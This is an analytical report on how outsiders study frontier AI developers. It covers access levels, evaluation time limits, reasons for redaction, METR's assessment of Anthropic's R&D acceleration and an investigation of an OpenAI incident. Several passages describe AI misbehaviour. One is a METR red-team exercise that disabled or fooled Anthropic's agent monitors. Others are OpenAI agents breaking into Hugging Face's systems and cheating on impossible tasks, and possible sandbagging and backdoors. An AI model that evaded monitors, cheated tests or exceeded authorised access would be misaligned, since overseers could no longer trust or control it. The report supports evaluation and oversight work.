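# Access limits on studying AI labs from outside, and what they do to case studies of frontier developers

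## What outsiders can examine, and why developers withhold the rest

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains, or is trying to train, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers, and China has several, including DeepSeek. These organisations let people use their models, for a fee or for free, but they keep private much of what they know about how they trained the models, how the models behaved in internal tests and what their staff use them for.

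Outside analysts, meaning those who study frontier developers without working for them, include academics, independent evaluators, journalists, rating bodies and government officials. They can examine only what a developer publishes, sells, must disclose by law or agrees to show, and the developer mostly decides what that includes. These limits affect what a study can find and which developers analysts can study in depth.

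### Case studies and their evidence

A case study is a detailed study of one organisation or episode. *The case study approach* (Crowe, Cresswell and colleagues, 2011), a guide for health researchers, describes its purpose as an in-depth understanding of a complex issue in its real-life setting. Researchers ask how and why events happened as they did, without changing one factor and holding the rest constant as they would in an experiment. No single document or witness can answer those questions, so researchers compare different kinds of evidence about the same events, which they call triangulation.

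Robert Yin, who wrote a standard handbook on case study research, lists six sources of evidence: documents, archival records, interviews, direct observation, participant observation (the researcher joins in the work) and physical artefacts. *The process flow and structure of an integrated stroke strategy*, a case study of stroke care in the Canadian province of Alberta, used all of these except artefacts.

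The easiest evidence to get about a frontier developer is often the artefact itself, the model. Anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to a released model, and where a developer publishes open weights (the model's parameters, free to download and run), anyone with enough hardware can examine the model's internals. Documents are also fairly plentiful, including research papers, securities filings, court papers and system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Interviews are harder to get because current staff seldom talk freely, so analysts rely on former staff or on journalists who have spoken to them. Direct observation is rare, and the nearest thing to participant observation is the embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

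These sources deserve different degrees of trust. A developer writes its own system card and picks most of the tests in it. It also writes its own securities filings, but the law punishes false statements to investors. A journalist chooses the questions, but the people who answer them may have a grievance or an interest in the outcome. Former employees have inside knowledge, but only of the period before they left.

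Access also influences which cases researchers choose. Crowe and colleagues advise picking cases that are interesting and also "hospitable to the inquiry". When they studied how English hospitals adopted electronic health records, a government agency had already chosen the hospitals that would go first. The team recruited one hospital but dropped it because competing demands there got in the way of access. The team also could not see the contracts between government departments and the software suppliers. It listed this as a main limitation because the contracts were relevant to why the roll-out went so slowly. Research on AI developers has a similar problem, known as a selection effect, in which the cases or evidence researchers can see differ systematically from those they cannot. A developer that welcomes reviewers may differ from one that turns them away in exactly the ways a reviewer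 would want to check.

### Cooperation, and the approval that comes with it

Business schools have written case studies of companies for generations, and their public rules are a convenient way to check the trade-offs of company cooperation. Harvard Business School's *Case Development*, a web page for researchers and host companies, distinguishes field cases, based on research at the company, from library cases, based only on public sources. Harvard's practice is especially relevant because, by the school's own figure, its faculty write nearly 80 percent of the cases that business schools use worldwide.

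A field case needs the company's consent at more than one point. Harvard faculty must get approval both to research a case and to publish it, according to the business education news site Poets&Quants (2015). Ivey Publishing, a large Canadian case publisher, describes its process in *Why Companies Say Yes to Case Studies*. The author interviews the main figure and sends the company a plan. If the company approves the plan, the author conducts one to three more interviews and writes a draft, which the company must review and approve before publication. Ivey's *Submission Guidelines for Cases and Teaching Notes* require a consent form for every field case. WDI Publishing's *Frequently Asked Questions by Featured Organizations* (2025) describes a more formal step, a legal document in which the organisation confirms that it has completely reviewed and approved the final version.

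A company that dislikes a draft of a field case can refuse to sign off on it, and then readers never see it, however accurate it was. This veto does not make the published cases false. Interviews and internal data give them a level of detail that a library case can hardly match, and WDI Publishing tells companies plainly that the writer is not there to produce promotional material. Ivey Publishing lets authors disguise a company whose reputation might suffer, but this is nearly useless for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that any telling detail would identify the company.

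A library case does not need anyone's approval, but its author can draw only on published sources. *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (Stanton, Higgins and colleagues, 2023), a Harvard case on the rise of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, illustrates this limit. It gives the size of GPT-2 as 1.5 billion parameters and that of GPT-3 as 175 billion, figures that OpenAI had published. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, so the case gives only an expert estimate of more than 1.7 trillion. A notice on the case also warns that Harvard does not intend its cases as sources of primary data.

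Business-school authors have since written about frontier developers directly. *Anthropic and the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an Ivey case by Bohlin and Bhardwaj set in 2026, examines Anthropic's position between commercial interests, ethical commitments and national security. Ivey's public listing gives the case's teaching aims but not whether Anthropic cooperated. A reader would want to know that before relying on the case for an account of, say, the company's motives.

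### Four kinds of access

For the model itself, researchers grade access by how far inside they can look.

An analyst with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to find out whether the model will write a working attack on a particular piece of software when asked, but not to establish that it has no backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger), because no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Poor test results are also ambiguous, since the model may lack the ability, be refusing, or be underperforming on purpose.

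Grey-box access adds some view of the model's inner workings or of output that the developer normally hides. One useful example is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model will produce a given next token (the word fragments in which models write). Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. An analyst with black-box access would need about 100,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. An analyst who can read the log-probability of each token in a chosen text can calculate the answer's probability after a single pass. Adding the log-probabilities is enough, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Grey-box access doesn't show which of the model's internal computations cause the answer. To find that out, the analyst has to alter those computations and observe what changes.

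White-box access means full access to a model's weights and internal computations. With it, an analyst can test whether the model still has a dangerous ability that training taught it not to show, for instance by changing its internal states or retraining it towards a different objective. But the analyst could not learn from the weights whether managers overruled a warning before the model's release.

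Outside-the-box access means access to the code, training data, internal test results, documents and staff around a model. With it, an analyst can check whether a developer ran a test that went worse than the one in its system card. But the analyst cannot learn from documents and interviews how the model would behave in a situation nobody at the company thought to test.

One kind of access does not make up for another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a backdoor remains very hard to detect from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. The kind of access that matters most depends on the research question. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that lack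 of access frequently limited their work, but that their needs varied greatly by field. A case study of an organisation will often gain more from outside-the-box access than from white-box access, since most of its questions concern people's decisions.

### Three access levels

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues started from this code to develop a common vocabulary for the deals that developers strike with outside evaluators. They combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the level below.

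| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's raw written reasoning and versions without safety training or filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, details of safeguards, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
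| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, control over sampling, further training on the evaluator's own data | Tool and sampling settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal computations, retraining towards any objective, full access to safety filters | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

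Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw written reasoning as black-box access. It fits the grey-box category better because developers normally hide it from customers, but the contents of the levels are the same either way.

The authors believe that AL1 matches what the code calls best practice, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 something more innovative, though they say this reading of the code is open to dispute. They judged that developers could already provide AL2. For AL3, they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they inferred current practice from public documents, and so would have missed any developer that quietly gave evaluators more access.

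### Ordinary testing before release

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had about one working week, well short of the twenty business days needed to meet even AL1.

Conditions for outside testers had not obviously improved by July 2026, when Axios published *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told the reporter that they now got days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reached its request limit before they could run a large test. Costs were also rising. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, but he would have had to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each in a market where governments also bid.

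Short tests are predictably biased toward missing dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues estimate that evaluators with three weeks or less can reuse existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. If such a test finds a dangerous ability, the finding is still valid, but a test that finds nothing may only mean the testers ran out of time. A case study that cites a clean result from an outside test should therefore state how long the test lasted and what access the testers had.

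Outside testing before release depends mostly on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' good side because access is voluntary, and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer does share private material, it typically does so under a one-off agreement whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Companies have similar influence over business-school field cases, but the publisher of a field case discloses that the company approved the text, while readers of an AI evaluation often cannot tell what the developer had the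 right to change.

Testing before release also misses whatever happens earlier. Developers use new models in their own work (internal deployment), often before the public gets them and sometimes without ever releasing them. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, so public release would be too late to start checking.

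The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that outsiders know least about the systems companies use only internally. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It attributes the main gaps in evidence about how developers build general-purpose AI to a lack of public information. According to the report, some developers are highly transparent, but the public and policymakers generally know little about how developers train, safeguard, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models. It describes disclosure about training data, evaluations and safety as limited and inconsistent. The inconsistency also makes developers harder to compare, because two companies may each publish a good deal without reporting any of the same items.

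### Four reasons for withholding

Bengio and colleagues write that developers sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. This is the most familiar reason for withholding information, and a better one than critics tend to allow. A developer may have spent a fortune on failed experiments to find a good way of selecting and filtering training data, and a rival who reads the method can skip those experiments. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can allow an evaluator to work out parts of a model's architecture. A model's full written reasoning is also commercially valuable, because developers can use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But companies in other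 industries routinely show their secrets to outsiders under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues list financial auditors, potential acquirers and testing laboratories, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about regulators in other high-stakes fields, who can verify confidential information without publishing it. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep a data-filtering method out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

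Developers also withhold access to prevent misuse and theft, which would mostly harm people outside the company. An evaluator who is allowed to retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get past them. A version of the model that never refuses could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and transcripts of biological tests may contain details about specific pathogens. If the weights are stolen, the developer cannot get them back out of circulation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might itself use published details of the safeguards to evade them. Of the four reasons for withholding access, this one most deserves the public's sympathy, at least for details that would work as instructions, but it does not justify withholding everything related to them. A developer can report how often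 a filter failed without publishing the prompts that got past it, and it can let evaluators work on site or through a connection that doesn't give them the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators are unlikely to leak information and that such measures can manage the risk.

Developers also withhold information to protect their reputation and legal position. Charnock and colleagues mention the damage if worrying model behaviour became public, and companies that Ivey Publishing approaches sometimes fear that a case writer is really an investigative journalist. The legal risk is easy to infer, since a developer that finds a fault, releases the model with a partial fix and publishes the finding gives any future plaintiff proof that it knew. Withholding such findings is often plain self-protection, but there is also a serious argument for it. Staff will record fewer concerns if they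 expect each one to end up in a headline or a courtroom, and publication makes a developer that tests hard look worse than one that barely tests. However, the same secrecy protects a negligent developer just as well as a candid one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that openness can earn a developer trust and that companies like to be seen as best in class. Those rewards go to developers with good practices to show, so an analyst should expect the published record to make practices look better than they are.

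Finally, developers withhold some information because it would help rivals go faster. Trade secrecy protects a developer's income, but the worry here is that if a method for speeding up AI research spreads, every developer, including the careless ones, will reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and everyone will have less time to prepare safeguards. Even a developer that cared nothing for profit would have this reason to stay quiet. Outsiders can't tell this motive from the commercial one, because a single redaction (the removal of a passage before publication) serves both. These passages are also among the most valuable to a case study, since they concern how developers use their own models to build the next ones. One partial check is whether the developer will show the material, in confidence, to a reviewer who builds no models. It would be hard, though not impossible, to explain a refusal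 by fear of rivals alone. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

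## Anthropic: eleven weeks of internal data and a redacted report

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has shown outside analysts more of its internal records than other frontier developers have. The fullest account of those records so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). If models help to build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

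METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (usage credit). METR's *Updates* page lists donation commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic therefore has little influence over METR's income, but it can affect METR's access. METR acknowledged in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes.

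### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's safety claims, each starting from a document Anthropic had written about itself. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. It warned that its review methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

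In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted version, this time with five passages withheld from the public. METR also used its own tests, including measurements of how long a task the model could complete. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR wrote two reviews, one of the February text and one of a March text that it expected the public version to resemble.

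The May 2026 review was the most critical of the three. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D in any field as very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. One answer matters in a small survey, because the person who left the question blank might have been the only one to say yes. Readers with only Anthropic's summary of the results could not have caught the mistake.

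METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the basis of the report alone, but by May it could also draw on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public reports of the model automating a key field. That absence is reasonable evidence when the public can use a model, but it would be worthless for a model that Anthropic used only internally, because nobody outside could make such a report.

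METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished material, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this through other projects. The agreed scope of its review also did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished material out of the public report.

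That spring, a METR researcher went beyond documents and spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR wrote in its June 2026 progress report that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. METR concluded that models of the time would have found it very hard to do the same. A finding like this requires access to the company's systems, because a published description of a monitor would not reveal how easily someone could disable it.

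### What METR could examine

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently its training methods used compute, figures for training compute in many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of code written, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about fifteen interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best informed on the subject.

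Anthropic withheld a few items from METR as too sensitive, kept some topics out of the interviews, and redacted METR's detailed description of the data, so readers have only the summary. Midway through, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and the public still has no outside answer. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

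Perhaps the most surprising limit is that METR did not try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to them for this project. Its access was therefore almost entirely outside-the-box. METR had more than fifty working days, well over the twenty that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum for their lowest access level, and it saw internal measurements that few outsiders have seen anywhere. But it lacked even black-box access to the models whose scores mattered most. METR could question the people who had produced those scores and look at sample tasks and graded answers, but it could not rerun the tests.

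### The benchmark estimate

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. When models answer nearly all of one benchmark correctly and it stops being informative, a combined index can still track progress as long as its makers keep adding harder tests.

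METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR therefore wrote that Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in one.

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. A composite index also has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether the step from an easy task to a medium one is as large as the step from a hard task to a harder one. The index therefore needs an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and that assumption affects the slope. When METR tried alternatives, its estimates ran from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

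METR's estimate was also lower in another check, at 1.4, when the analysis included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later growth could be an artefact of measurement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also cautioned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

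### The broader judgement

METR's headline conclusion is a staff judgement based on the AECI scores, the interviews and the internal data, though it resembles a rounded version of the benchmark result. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and there was disagreement within the team. An error in the AECI calculation would weaken the judgement but might well not overturn it. Readers can't tell how much it would weaken it, because most of the other evidence is missing from the public version.

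Both figures are for tasks with a clear specification and a gradable answer. METR was less sure how far the speed-up extends to broader work, such as deciding which research question is worth a month of effort. The AECI may overstate progress because it favours tasks that are easy to verify, but at times it has also understated growth in models' practical effects.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although Anthropic's yearly increases in compute account for part of its ordinary progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent, but called this figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that AI had made it practical to try many more ideas, because each had once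 taken a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one, but said it was not confident in this result. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a team that had left after three weeks might have reported one of the earlier views.

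### Why staff feel faster than the company moves

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive in October as they would have been without AI. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

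It had good reason to, because it had already seen people misjudge how AI affects their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The models of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so we can infer little about Anthropic now from the slowdown. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect on their own work.

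Even if the staff were exactly right, a twelvefold gain for each person would not make the company twelve times faster. For example, a project might spend half its time on desk work and half waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the desk work twelve times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes half its old time plus a twenty-fourth, or about 54 percent, which makes it only about 1.85 times faster. So the Slack polls and METR's estimate could both be correct.

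Public discussion of Anthropic's productivity before November mixed the same quantities. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure implied. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found in all of them that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. The assumption about quality is an obvious one to question, because code takes little effort to produce with a model, and the extra lines may include a lot that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

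Others were more sceptical. Anthropic had associated its Claude Mythos Preview model with a fourfold productivity gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, takes this to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and staff who did four hours of work in every hour. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

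These are all estimates of how much faster people work. The 1.6 is not a nearly accurate forecast just because it is close to METR's 1.9. Labour is only one input to a better model, so an engineering speed-up of 1.6 might raise the growth of benchmark scores by much less.

### What public evidence had missed

Analysts who wanted to measure capability growth itself had to use released models. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves, the slowest of them a straight line, to series such as the scores of models that beat every earlier release. This is a sound way to study the public frontier, but the data include only released models, and the record-setting series follows whichever company is ahead, so it can't isolate one developer's pace.

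Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at revenue among other measures. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's growth rate changed, because OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Revenue is also a distant proxy for capability.

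Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it had added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small and well within the confidence interval. The unreleased models mattered more for determining whether Anthropic had made a single jump or had moved to a faster pace. Suppose a company's scores have been rising by 10 points a year, and its next model lands 5 points above the old trend line. If the company found a one-off improvement, its later models will stay about 5 points above the line and climb at the old rate, but if the rate itself has gone up, the gap will keep widening. It takes scores from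 the next few models to tell which has happened.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was the company's surprising model. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. The newest models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were available only inside the company. Their training ended in July, in August to September and in September to October respectively. Including them in the data made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. An outsider who analysed the released models correctly in October could still have missed this change.

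METR dated each model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, while public data use the release date, which may be months later. A constant delay would shift the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. But if a developer starts holding models back for longer, its progress will seem from outside to be slowing down even if it isn't. Some models never appear in the public data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to release it.

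Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR's report confirms the second point in general terms, saying that a marked acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on computing power. Greenblatt's forecast is harder to use because Mowshowitz does not define what was supposed to speed up. If Greenblatt meant overall capability growth, METR's central estimate is well above his forecast, although the low end of METR's plausible range just touches the top of it. If he meant something else, the comparison fails for the same reason as the comparisons with staff productivity.

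The August risk report contained a second gap between public and private evidence. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly compared with how fast the work would go without AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version, which according to Brinsa gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97.

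Anthropic's public sentence was defensible on those numbers, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was also misleading. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

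### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended heavily on it. These terms are better for readers than those many evaluators get, because they at least let METR tell readers where information is missing. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

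The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability Anthropic's methods get from the same computing power), and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. McCandlish also argued that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying. McCandlish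 described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

The argument is serious, because an account of which methods had produced which gains would be valuable to every rival, careful or not. Anthropic's case is also stronger because it showed the evidence to METR, which builds no competing models. A developer that only wanted to hide bad news would be unlikely to have invited METR to spend eleven weeks with its data. But the argument justifies withholding details of methods better than it justifies withholding aggregate results. A rival probably couldn't go much faster from knowing, say, that the acceleration in one broad stage of training was larger than in another, yet the public report gives no such breakdown. Without the redacted text, outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts concerned methods.

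Other analysts can score the released models to see whether Anthropic's AECI figures look reasonable, and they can dispute METR's choice of October 2025 as the dividing point. They can't check the scores of the unreleased models, the guess that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, or the finding that no bottleneck is in sight. This last finding deserves particular caution because METR had little confidence in it and it bears most directly on whether progress will speed up further.

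Peer review normally offers some protection in such cases because a second expert may interpret the same data differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. So the public has to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. Even without publishing the full report, Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator under the same terms. Officials could also demand it, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena it.

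### What one willing company can say about the others

Anthropic chose both to be studied and when. McCandlish wrote that the company started the process earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that the work was separate from its later commitment to host embedded evaluators. A company that didn't expect acceleration would have had less reason to invite METR, so Anthropic is a poor guide to the average developer.

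The direction of the selection effect is less clear. In September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. A finding of rapid acceleration supports that call. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the same finding could help convince investors that its technology was improving quickly. Neither motive shows that METR's estimate is wrong, and METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic, above all that the company's own public report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic might have been less eager to repeat the exercise if METR had found no acceleration.

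The 1.9 figure should not be applied to other developers, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because a developer's gain from its own models depends on how good those models are, how its researchers use them and how much computing power it can spare for experiments. The 1.4 estimate from all developers' models can't be used instead, because it comes from a variant of the same benchmark analysis and doesn't show how any other company works internally.

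The problem of unreleased models does apply to other developers. Any developer that uses a model internally before releasing it has a more recent record than the public, so an analyst who relies on launches will notice a change of pace late. The size of the error will vary between companies and over time. It will be small for a developer that releases everything within weeks, but a developer that keeps its best models for its own researchers could double its pace without any change visible from outside.

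Closing that gap would not require eleven weeks of access. Anthropic let METR plot its unreleased models on a public chart, under code names, and state when their training ended. Other developers could publish the same few numbers for their own unreleased models without explaining how they trained them.

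## OpenAI: an outside investigation after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave METR access because of a security incident, whereas Anthropic invited METR to study its research that same summer at a time Anthropic chose. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said that the incident was mainly the work of a research model it used only internally, and that the models' actions did not fit the goals of the tasks it had set them.

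On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on an independent investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. That gave them a combined 18 working days on site, compared with roughly 140 for METR's later study at Anthropic. METR used about $400,000 of free usage credit from OpenAI to analyse the data. It published the findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

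### Seven questions

The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents (copies of a model working on their own) had received, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries in a post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

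METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the way the instructions require. METR's inference is sensible, but the obvious way to check it would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. METR could not do this because it had no way to query the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. METR did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was also involved, but Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

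METR had asked for more than this in an earlier post. According to The Decoder, it wanted to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents, and suggested that an even more thorough inquiry would involve removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changed. The agreement with OpenAI left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were.

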